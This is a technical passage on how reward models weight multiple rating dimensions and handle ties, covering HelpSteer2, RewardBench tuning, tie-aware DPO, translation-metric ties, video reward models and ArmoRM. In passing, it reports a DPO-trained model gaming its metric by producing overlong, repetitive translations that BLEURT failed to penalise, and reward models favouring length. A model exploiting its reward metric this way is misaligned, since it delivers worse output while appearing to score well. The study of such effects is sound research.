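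These two scales would strongly influence the total. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.03 if they are uncorrelated and 1.26, almost the same as that of helpfulness, if their correlation is 0.5.

Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, so each accounts for 89% of the variance in the other. They overlap partly because the guidelines describe helpfulness as an overall quality rating, while correctness also covers completeness and whether the response did what the user asked. Adding both scores counts nearly the same judgment twice, but this does some good here because it offsets the two style scales, complexity and verbosity. Without helpfulness, those two would make up half of the four remaining scores.

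In the 2023 data, the other dimensions add little to correctness as a predictor of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues' regression on all four scores explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone, with its correlation of 0.853, explains 72.7%. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny one can be significant.

### How often the ratings tied

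In HelpSteer2, around 29% of training pairs tied on helpfulness. The team used the ratings for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on pairs of one preferred and one rejected response. They labeled the response with the higher helpfulness score as preferred and discarded pairs with equal scores, which left 7,221 of about 10,150 pairs.

The companion paper, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), reports a similar rate of ties. The second response had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, so about 27% tied. For one dimension with a standard deviation of 1.27, the bell-curve formula for independent scores gives 22%. The actual rate is higher, probably because two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality and because the scores bunch near the top of the scale. Rounding may also contribute, since each score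 is an average over three people, which the team seems to have rounded to a whole number.

The same annotators also compared the two responses directly. They could call either one slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but they could not declare a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, they showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, or about 12% of all tasks. In these cases the annotators saw a difference too small for the five-level scale to record.

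Direct comparisons also produced ties. The team averaged three people's preferences, coded from −3 to 3, and rounded the result, which was zero in 22% of tasks. Most of these ties come from the averaging, because three people who must each choose a side always produce a majority. If two people call the first response slightly better and one calls the second slightly better, the average is −⅓, which rounds to zero. The team left the tied pairs out of training because it considered the preference too uncertain. Other researchers have developed training methods that keep ties.

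The published percentages imply that about 15% of tasks tied on both measures, 12% on helpfulness only and 7% on preference only. Helpfulness scores therefore separate the two responses in 73% of tasks, preferences do so in 78%, and at least one of the measures does so in 85%.

Adding up all five ratings would break many of the ties in helpfulness, often in the wrong direction. When two responses are equal in both helpfulness and correctness, only coherence and the two style scales can separate them, so the longer or more complex response will often get the higher total. But the team instructed annotators comparing responses to choose the shorter one if the two were equal in every other way.

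### A weighted score found by search

Later rounds of training used new responses that nobody had rated. A reward model predicted their scores on all five dimensions, and the team combined three of the predictions into what it called a goodness score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

For each of 20,000 prompts, a chatbot wrote ten responses, and the ones with the highest and lowest goodness became a training pair. In the example about religious comments, the formula gives "No" 7.6 points and the full sentence 6.95, so the more helpful answer ranks first.

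The predictions are decimal numbers and almost never tie exactly, but it is worth checking what the formula would do with whole-number ratings from people. Let a, b and c be the differences between two responses in helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The responses tie if 0.65a + 0.8b + 0.45c = 0. Multiplying by 20 gives

13a + 16b + 9c = 0

where a, b and c are whole numbers from −4 to 4. Since 9c is a multiple of 9, 13a + 16b must be one too, and for each value of a only one value of b makes it so. Solving for c then gives a value outside the scale in most cases. Apart from a = b = c = 0, the only solutions are (3, −3, 1) and (4, −1, −4), and the same two with all signs reversed.

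Both patterns are very unlikely in practice. In (3, −3, 1), one response is three points more helpful but three points less correct, although these two scores nearly always move together. In (4, −1, −4), a perfectly helpful but completely incoherent response ties with a completely useless but perfectly coherent one. With equal weights on the same three dimensions, 60 patterns cancel out. If the scores were independent and all five levels equally common, the searched weights would cut the tie rate from 11.2% to 1.1%, and most of the remaining ties would be between responses with identical scores on all three dimensions.

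Most sets of uneven weights would also remove nearly all cancellation ties, and this formula doesn't change the ranking much. The published spreads and correlations imply that goodness computed from the human ratings has a correlation of at least 0.95 with helpfulness alone, whatever the correlation between correctness and coherence.

### What tuning on RewardBench does to the results

The team chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each of its 2,985 tasks has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and a model gets the task right if it scores the chosen response higher. The team used the same weights, which an appendix lists in full, when it evaluated its reward models on RewardBench.

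| Dimension | Weight, 70-billion-parameter model | Weight, 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 (probable) |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The larger model's helpfulness weight is uncertain because the paper prints it as "0, 3", apparently with a comma in place of the decimal point. In both models, the search gave verbosity a negative weight, whereas a plain total gives it the same positive weight as correctness. Complexity has a larger weight than coherence, although its correlation with helpfulness is much weaker. Its weight may be larger because complex answers also tend to be long, in which case the complexity and verbosity weights together would favour expert content and penalise padding.

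In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the team searched for weights for its own five-score model by trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each dimension and comparing the resulting RewardBench scores. With 21 values for each of five weights, the grid has about 4.1 million combinations, although many differ only in scale and give the same ranking.

The RewardBench scores therefore don't show how well the weights work on new cases. Chance error is probably a small part of the problem, since there are only five weights and almost 3,000 tasks. The weights may also suit this benchmark better than they suit people's preferences in general. The overall score averages four categories, so a quarter of it comes from mathematics and code, where each task compares a correct solution with an incorrect one. This may be why correctness has a larger weight than helpfulness. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated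 hardly any code, because the team had filtered it out.

RewardBench also contains patterns that have nothing to do with quality. In its mathematics tasks, for example, the chosen responses put the final answer in a box, while the rejected ones put it under a heading. For some of the harder chat tasks, GPT-4 decided which response was better, which favors models trained on GPT-4's judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, which already scored above 95% on it.

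The team used RewardBench to make several choices, including the weights and which saved version of each model to use. After publication, the benchmark's maintainers found 42 training prompts that shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. Removing them and retraining lowered one model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. Neither paper compares the searched weights with equal ones, so it is unknown whether the searched weights work better.

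### One overall rating instead of five

The companion paper compared the five-score model with a simpler one trained to predict only helpfulness. The simpler model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the five-score model with searched weights scored 92.4. The difference is small, but the five-score model had an advantage because the team had chosen its weights on RewardBench itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the simpler model also needs no weighted sum, and that its training involves no conflict between objectives.

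The five-score model did better in one category, Chat-Hard, with 85.5 against 84.2. Its tasks pair a good response with a great one, so the separate scores may help with close decisions. This is weak evidence, because the labels came from GPT-4 and the weights were tuned.

When annotators give one overall rating, they combine the qualities themselves. The goal here is to reproduce human judgment, not to predict an outside event as in Dawes's studies, so the main risk is that annotators combine the qualities inconsistently. In the filtered data, they agreed on helpfulness about as well as on correctness (0.791 and 0.793). With a single rating, however, nobody can change the weights afterwards, for example for a user who wants shorter answers.

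The team then combined the helpfulness ratings with the direct preferences. It trained one kind of model to predict ratings and another on preference pairs, using the Bradley–Terry method. Standard Bradley–Terry training treats every pair alike, but the team's scaled version multiplies each pair's penalty by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better".

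| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Five ratings, searched weights | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences only, usual form | 91.5 |
| Preferences only, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs derived from ratings | 92.9 |
| Preferences, then helpfulness ratings | 92.2 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences scaled by strength | 93.7 |
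| Same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Training on ratings alone worked about as well as training on preferences alone, and the best results came from training on ratings first and then on preferences. The last step, extrapolation, multiplies the change that the second stage made to the model's parameters by about 1.5. The team tried 28 extrapolation factors, so part of the 0.4 gain from this step may also come from picking the best of them.

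The second stage did not improve on the score of 93.0 when it used pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, but it raised the score to 93.7 when it used direct preferences. The preferences therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, which fits the finding that annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal scores. A chatbot trained on direct preferences also scored higher than one trained on pairs derived from ratings, with 40.4 against 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chatbot answers. On Arena Hard, a test with harder prompts, they scored 52.8 and 47.7, both below the model's 55.7 before this training.

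These preferences also reflect the team's guidelines, under which annotators put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and favour the higher priority in any trade-off. This hierarchy is less strict than a lexicographic rule, because annotators still judge how large each difference is. Weights fitted to these preferences will partly reflect the guidelines.

A language model classified annotators' explanations of their choices and found that 61% discussed correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness is only 0.06, even though annotators care about length. They want more of it in some answers and less in others, so the effects largely cancel out in the correlation.

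A reward model trained on single overall judgments can still learn to favour length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used a newer benchmark, RM-Bench, to test the model that had scored 94.1. RM-Bench varies the length and formatting of correct and incorrect responses. The model was right 92.2% of the time when the better response was longer or had more formatting, but 48.0% of the time, slightly below chance, when the worse response had that advantage. The original HelpSteer project had collected separate verbosity ratings to avoid this bias. A similar test of the five-score model would show whether its negative weight on verbosity helps.

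### What later releases collected

From 2025 the team moved away from publishing scores on fixed dimensions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, argue that such scores may be too limited, because a low mark for correctness doesn't show where in a long answer the mistakes are. They asked more than 7,000 annotators to describe each response's strengths and weaknesses in 2 to 10 sentences, and had other annotators edit many of the responses using this feedback. Each comment still began with an overall verdict, from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".

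*HelpSteer3-Preference* added direct preferences for 40,476 pairs of responses, again without a tie option. Under its guidelines, annotators still had to give five scores, but the dataset consists of the preferences. The release includes pairs whose average preference rounds to zero, although the team did not train on them. Such ties were more common in the multilingual part, where verdicts clustered around zero, than in the general, science and code parts, where verdicts clustered around a clear preference for one side. The team suggests this may be because a different company supplied the multilingual annotators, or because the multilingual prompts were easier.

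The new guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity normally count only if the responses are equal on everything else. Annotators must weigh errors by their effect, not their number. In the guidelines' example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, and the other gets both right but names England. A checklist with equal weights would choose the second answer because it has one error instead of two, but under the guidelines the first should win because it gets the main point right.

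The importance of each quality also seemed to vary with the task. Words related to correctness appeared in 62% of explanations for science prompts and 49% of those for general prompts. A single set of weights can't reflect this, which is one reason other researchers let the weights depend on the prompt.

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned the written comments into yes/no judgments. They argue that people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially on narrow qualities, and that "concise or not" is easier to judge than degrees of concision. A language model extracted principles such as clarity or accuracy of information from each comment and recorded whether the response satisfied them. They dropped the 13.8% of principles that were only partly satisfied, and kept a principle only if all the other annotators of the response had mentioned something similar. About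 100,000 of 1.2 million judgments remained, covering 1,414 different principles.

On average, only 1.27 principles per comment survived. These differ between responses, and two responses may have none in common, so there is often no rating vector to add up. The reward model takes a principle as input alongside the response and judges whether the response satisfies it. Users can choose the principle, but a user who cares about several still has to combine the verdicts. The best models trained this way scored 86.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.7% for the reward model that had reached 94.1 on RewardBench. Their training data also differed.

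## Translation and summarization: keeping ties instead of discarding them

The HelpSteer2 team discarded tied pairs before training, and many developers do the same. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the developers of the Llama 3 and Qwen2 language models, who trained only on pairs with a clear winner. But a tie can be useful information, which this practice throws away. If careful readers call two translations equally good, a scoring rule that puts one far above the other is wrong.

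Ties in people's overall judgments are also evidence about the weights. Suppose readers judge two answers to be equally good, and the answers' ratings for correctness, tone and format are (4, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 3). This suggests that the weight on correctness is about the average of the weights on tone and format, as it would be with equal weights. A researcher who deletes such ties and keeps only the pairs with a winner loses this evidence for equal weights.

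A tie is weaker evidence about the models that wrote the two answers than about the answers themselves. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes on pairs of chatbot answers, 30–40% of which were ties. Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally able, and move their ratings closer together. Skipping these updates improved predictions of later votes by 0.5–3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, while skipping the same number of random votes made almost no difference. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but similar model ratings barely predicted them. Two models can both answer an easy question correctly even if one is much better overall. Ties are still useful for learning what makes an answer good, because that involves comparing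 answers rather than models.

### Two models that allow for ties

The Bradley–Terry model gives all the probability to a win for either side. Chen and colleagues use two older extensions that reserve some of it for a tie. In both, d = S(A) − S(B) is the difference between the two scores, and a number ν controls how common ties are.

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed that judges perceive the difference between two items imprecisely and declare a tie when it seems smaller than some threshold. If the threshold is the natural logarithm of ν, then

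P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + νe^d)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

With ν = 1 the threshold is zero, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Roger Davidson's 1970 model starts from a different requirement, that allowing ties should not change the odds between A winning and B winning. Davidson also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances:

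P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A wins) × P(B wins))

Here ν = 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 in the first model and 1 in the second, so that items with equal scores tie half the time. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the two answers above score 3.0 and 2.5, so d is 0.5.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 62% | none | 38% |
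| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 35% | 48% | 17% |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 32% | 49% | 19% |

The two extensions give similar results for such a close pair. Among judges who pick a winner, 62% pick A under Davidson's model, the same as under Bradley–Terry, and 68% pick A under Rao and Kupper's. The models differ more when one item is far ahead. With a score difference of 4, the chance of a tie is 21% under Davidson's model and 5% under Rao and Kupper's.

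### Adding ties to preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the HelpSteer2 team also used, needs no separate reward model. It scores each response by how much its log-probability has risen since training began, multiplied by a constant β, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to push the preferred response's score above the rejected one's.

Chen and colleagues first tested the effect of adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training. For translation, they used a model to generate 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of all pairs were ties. For summarization, they trained a DPO model on all the existing pairs, each with a labelled winner, and used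 it to find the closest pair for each prompt. They treated these pairs, about 14,000 or 15% of the total, as ties.

Ordinary DPO has no label for a tie, so each tied pair still had a nominal winner. The tie-aware versions replace the Bradley–Terry formula with one of the two extensions and train on the same pairs, with the ties marked. The table gives each method's best result over several values of β. For summaries, it shows how often a reward model ranked them above human-written ones.

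| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | French–English, BLEURT | Summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 61.6 | 74.8 | 37.5% |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 76.5 | 71.5% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 76.4 | 69.5% |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 68.0% |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 76.6 | 71.5% |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO slightly lowered the best score on all three tasks. The tie-aware versions avoided this loss in translation, but their best scores were hardly better than those from discarding the ties. In summarization, only Davidson's version matched ordinary DPO on clear pairs. The win rates come from 256 summaries, so chance alone can easily move them by three points.

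In Chinese–English translation, the clearer benefit is that the tie-aware versions changed the model less. KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Ordinary DPO scored 67.1 at a divergence of about 30, while the tie-aware versions reached the same score at 12 to 13. In summarization, the tie-aware versions won 68% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 64%, but the tie-aware versions had a slightly higher divergence, about 12 compared with 10.

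Large changes are risky because a model can learn to exploit the metric. The table leaves out one ordinary DPO run that scored 67.7 on Chinese–English with a divergence of 174. Its translations were three times as long as the human ones and full of repetition, which BLEURT did not penalise.

Ties keep the model close to its starting point because a pair with a true preference of 50–50 should have a score difference of zero. In DPO, this means that training should leave the relative probability of the two responses unchanged. The tie-aware loss is lowest at that point, whereas ordinary DPO pushes the two responses apart because one is labeled the winner. To check that these labels meant little, Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied summary pair. Ordinary DPO then won 60.9% of comparisons instead of 58.6%. At the same β, both tie-aware versions won at least 68%.

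Training on ties also helped models recognise them. On new translation pairs, half of them tied, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs and 33% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties, raising overall accuracy from 60% to 73%. But all these ties came from BLEURT or another model, and Chen and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset with ties labelled by people.

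Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, faced the same lack of human data. They proved that if annotators without a tie option choose at random between equally good responses, a Bradley–Terry model will underestimate how strong preferences are. In the example above, A would win 35% of comparisons outright and half of the 48% that are ties, or 59% in total. The fitted score difference would be 0.38 instead of 0.5, although the order of the items doesn't change.

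They then had two language models mark ties in a dataset of over 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses. One marked 847 ties and the other 3,553, so the team trained on smaller samples in which it could vary the share of ties. Each model judged the results when the other had marked the ties. The tie-aware version's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was highest when every pair was a tie. This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tie-aware version won against a model that had learned from nearly random labels. Training on ties alone should leave the tie-aware version almost unchanged, since all score differences in DPO start at zero, where its loss on ties is already at its lowest.

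### When translators' scores tie

Human scores for machine translation contain real ties. Under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, expert translators mark each error, and each error carries a fixed penalty based on its severity. In the usual version, the penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 point for most minor errors. MQM is therefore a weighted sum with unequal weights set in advance, but it can still produce cancellation ties, for example between a translation with one major error and another with five minor errors.

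Most MQM ties have a simpler cause. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) compared translations of the same sentence in data from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference.

| Language pair | Pairs with equal MQM scores | Pairs where both have no errors |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 53% | 40% |
| Chinese–English | 42% | 32% |
| English–Russian | 44% | 29% |

Two translations without errors tie under any severity weights because their ratings are identical. New weights could break at most the other ties, which make up 10–15% of all pairs. As translation systems improve, more of their output will be free of errors and ties will become more common.

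WMT uses human scores to rank automatic metrics, and for years it did so with versions of Kendall's τ. This statistic counts the pairs that a metric and the human scores put in the same order and subtracts those they put in opposite orders. None of the versions gives a metric credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gets all six pairs that people scored as equal wrong. The version of τ that WMT used from 2017 to 2020 gives the first metric 0.78 and the second a perfect 1.

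That version ignores ties in the human scores but counts every tie in the metric's scores as an error. Breaking the metric's ties at random can therefore improve its result, because about half of the guesses will be right. For one metric that often ties, this raised τ from −0.46 to about 0.15 without adding any information about the translations.

The version that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 has the opposite problem. It is undefined when all the scores for a sentence are equal, and WMT left such sentences out of the average. So a metric isn't tested on the hardest sentences if it gives all translations of each one the same score. MaTESe ranked above Metric-X this way, with 0.281 against 0.270. Its average covered 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

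Deutsch and colleagues propose to count how often the metric is right, with ties as a third possible answer:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the correct order + correctly predicted ties) / all pairs

In the example with six translations, the two metrics get 93% and 60%. But many metrics produce long decimal numbers and almost never tie, so they would be marked wrong on the pairs that people scored as equal. *Tie calibration* treats any difference below a threshold as a tie. It tries the possible thresholds and keeps the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy.

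The choice of statistic greatly changes the rankings. A metric that prompts GPT-4 for a score ranked first of 18 on English–German under the 2022 statistic, 15th under the older one and sixth under calibrated accuracy. WMT's organisers adopted calibrated accuracy for individual translations in 2023 and used it again in 2024.

Calibrated accuracies need a baseline, because calling every pair a tie gives 53.4% on English–German, and the best metric reached only 60.5%. The threshold also depends on the data. On Chinese–English, a threshold chosen on the 2021 scores worked poorly on the 2022 scores, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on the test data. The resulting ties also don't form a ranking. If the threshold is slightly above 1, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't.

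The same measure could be used for aggregation rules. Yang and colleagues give half credit for every tie in their tests of checklists, which is reasonable when people had to pick a winner. But if people could declare a tie, an equal-weight sum should get full credit for tying on the pairs they called ties.

### Human preferences with a tie option

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected the human labels that the 2024 studies lacked. They hired annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of AI-generated videos. The annotators could choose either video or a tie for visual quality, motion and match with the prompt. The researchers then trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula and another with Rao and Kupper's, setting ν to 5. The table's figures for accuracy with ties use tie calibration.

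| Judgment | With ties: Bradley–Terry | With ties: Rao–Kupper | Without ties: Bradley–Terry | Without ties: Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 52.3% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| Motion | 59.4% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Match with prompt | 53.1% | 53.6% | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Overall | 61.2% | 61.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |

The tie-aware model recognised ties in visual quality and motion much better than the ordinary model did, but picked winners about equally well. For motion, the ordinary model's 59.4% was hardly better than random scores, which reached 59.1% after calibration because so many pairs were ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same tie-aware loss, with the same setting, for a newer video reward model.

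A tie is less informative when it comes from ratings of single items. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked individual videos as pass or fail on qualities such as whether people or objects looked deformed. Two videos that both pass may be equally good, but one failing video can be much worse than another. *SoliReward* compared three ways of training on these labels.

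| Treatment of ties | Training pairs | Accuracy | Realism of people in generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | 350,000 | 77.6% | 0.869 |
| Model all explicitly | 650,000 | 77.8% | 0.870 |
| Half credit, only when both pass | 500,000 | 78.3% | 0.900 |

The last method did best even though it used fewer pairs than the second, so choosing the right ties mattered more than keeping all of them. The gain in accuracy was small, but the video generator trained with this reward model improved more. Lian and colleagues argue that without ties, a reward model can give a few passing videos very high scores for irrelevant features, and the generator then learns to imitate those features.

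### Comparing the options

The formulas show how each method changes the estimated scores. Suppose again that the true difference between two items is 0.5 and that equal items tie half the time. The last two columns give the difference that would be estimated with unlimited data, using a Bradley–Terry fit in every row except the last, which uses the tie-aware fit.

| Method | Pairs kept | If judges follow Rao–Kupper | If judges follow Davidson |
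|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | about half | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Half credit to each side | all | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Pick a winner at random | all | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Model ties explicitly, with the right model | all | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Giving each item half credit produces the same result on average as picking a random winner, without the added noise, so there is little reason to break ties at random. All four methods keep the two items in the right order, which may be why the choice of method had so little effect on how often models picked the right winner. In *RENEW* (2026), where a simulated judge compared predictions about puzzle games, discarding ties and giving half credit also led to similar errors, and neither was consistently better. The choice matters more when someone needs to know how large a difference is, or whether there is one.

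Asking people to compare tied items directly can add information that their ratings lack, but it requires new labels. HelpSteer2's annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal ratings, and Liu, Liu and colleagues report the same for videos. Direct comparisons can also be less reliable. Lian and colleagues found chance-corrected agreement of 0.35 on comparisons and 0.49 on pass/fail judgments in a test with five annotators.

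Tie-aware training is appropriate only if people themselves judged the items to be tied. People may well prefer one of two items that have the same equal-weight total. If a researcher labels scores of (4, 2, 2) and (2, 3, 3) for correctness, tone and format as a tie because both total 8, the model learns to give correctness exactly the average of the weights for tone and format. The fitted weights would then reproduce the equal weights used to create the label.

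## ArmoRM and its successors: reward models that learn the weights

A single set of weights, like the one the HelpSteer2 team found by search, gives each quality the same importance for every prompt. But safety matters much more when someone asks about mixing cleaning products than when they ask for help with algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that learns its weights from preference pairs and changes them with the prompt. In later studies, the gain from learned weights over equal ones ranged from almost nothing to about six percentage points.

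### Predicting nineteen ratings

ArmoRM starts from a version of the language model Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, that four of its five authors and other colleagues had already trained as a reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, this model computes a long list of numbers, f(x, y). The researchers left the model unchanged and added one linear layer W, which turns those numbers into 19 predicted ratings. They chose W to make the squared error

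‖Wᵀf(x, y) − r‖²

as small as possible on average, where r is the response's actual rating vector. Training on ratings keeps information that preference pairs lose. If a developer converts ratings into pairs, responses that scored 5 and 1 get the same label as responses that scored 3 and 2.

The ratings came from eight datasets. People rated two of them, and language models rated the others.

| Source | Dimensions | Examples | Raters |
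|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | 35,000 | people |
| BeaverTails | safe or unsafe | 30,000 | people |
| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | 240,000 | GPT-4 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | five qualities of code, such as style and readability | 50,000 | language models |
| Prometheus | one overall score | 200,000 | language models |
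| Three smaller sets | two overall scores, plus more ratings of instruction following | 30,400 | language models |

People therefore supplied the ratings for six of the 19 dimensions and about 11% of the examples. The team converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Each example has ratings only on its own dataset's dimensions, so the team trained on those and skipped the others. Some dimensions are nearly duplicates, such as HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The team kept them separate because different raters had followed different instructions.

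### Removing the correlation with length

Most of the 19 predicted ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so almost any positive weights would have rewarded long answers. The HelpSteer2 search dealt with this by giving verbosity a negative weight. ArmoRM allows no negative weights, so the team corrected each rating before weighting it:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r_verbosity

They chose each λᵢ so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with the verbosity rating across the responses in UltraFeedback. Rank correlation gives no simple formula for λᵢ. With the ordinary correlation coefficient, λᵢ would be the correlation between the uncorrected rating and the verbosity rating, times the ratio of their standard deviations.

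Verbosity's own term becomes zero because the whole score is subtracted from itself. If the other dimensions have weights gᵢ, the total still contains −(Σgᵢλᵢ) × r_verbosity, so a higher verbosity score still lowers the total whenever the λᵢ are positive.

The correction for length works on average over one dataset, but it may not suit every prompt. A longer answer may be better for someone who asks for a detailed lesson plan, and the correction reduces the credit it gets. On other prompts, some of the bias towards length may remain.

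### Weights that depend on the prompt

The weights come from a small neural network, the *gate*. Its input is f(x), the numbers that the language model computes for the prompt alone. Its output is 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) × r′ᵢ(x, y)

The team trained only the gate at this stage. They used the Bradley–Terry model but multiplied the difference between the two scores by an extra number, β. The ratings lie roughly between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, so two scores rarely differ by more than 1. Without β, the model would therefore rarely give the higher-scoring response more than a 73% chance of being preferred. The team started β at 100 and let training adjust it.

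The gate can reverse a preference, as in this invented example with two weighted dimensions. Suppose λ is 0 for safety and 0.25 for helpfulness. The gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 for a prompt about dangerous chemicals and 0.2 for a crime story request, and the remaining weight goes to helpfulness.

| | Safety | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness | Score, chemicals | Score, story |
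|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.805 | 0.520 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.625 | 0.700 |

Response A wins on the first prompt and response B on the second, by 0.18 each time. With equal weights, they tie. Any fixed weights would either tie them or favour the same response on both prompts, so if people's preferences reverse like this, a fixed rule must get at least one prompt wrong.

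For any single prompt, ArmoRM's score is still a weighted sum, so a high rating on one quality can offset a low rating on another. The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so the weight on safety can't rise when the answer to an innocent question is dangerous.

*Mecellem Models* (2026) uses the same design in a reward model for Turkish legal text, with five dimensions of legal quality and weights that depend on the area of law or type of question.

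### How much the gate adds

To test the gate, the team also fitted one fixed set of 19 weights to the same preference pairs, with the same correction for verbosity. The table compares the two versions on RewardBench, the benchmark the HelpSteer2 team used. The last category, a collection of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. The Bradley–Terry row shows the reward model that ArmoRM started from.

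| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one score | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 ratings, fixed learned weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| 19 ratings, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The gate raised the overall score by 4.1 points, 3.2 of which came from the Chat-Hard category. GPT-4 supplied many of ArmoRM's training ratings and some of Chat-Hard's labels, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with GPT-4. The gate added only 2 points on safety, the researchers' example of why weights should vary, because fixed weights already did well there.

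This is good evidence that prompt-dependent weights can beat fixed ones, since the two versions differ only in the weighting. It doesn't show that either version beats equal weights, which the team did not test.

Learning the weights took far more data than the studies of the 1970s had. The gate has about six million parameters, compared with 19 for the fixed version, and the team trained it on roughly a million preference pairs. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor, so the main requirement is labeled data.

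Some of those labels may already reflect a weighting rule. About a third of the pairs came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses instead of picking a winner. Developers usually turn these ratings into pairs by comparing either GPT-4's overall scores or the averages of the other four ratings. A gate trained on pairs made from the averages would partly learn to imitate an equal-weight sum.

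### ENCORE: weights from the spread of the ratings

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, looked for weights that need no preference labels. Their method, ENCORE, gives less weight to a rule if its ratings are spread more evenly over the scale. They measure this spread by entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of responses at each rating level. Entropy is zero if every response has the same rating and highest if all levels are equally common. The weight of rule k is then

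wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)

with τ = 2. A larger τ brings the weights closer to equality, and a smaller one concentrates them on the rules with the lowest entropy.

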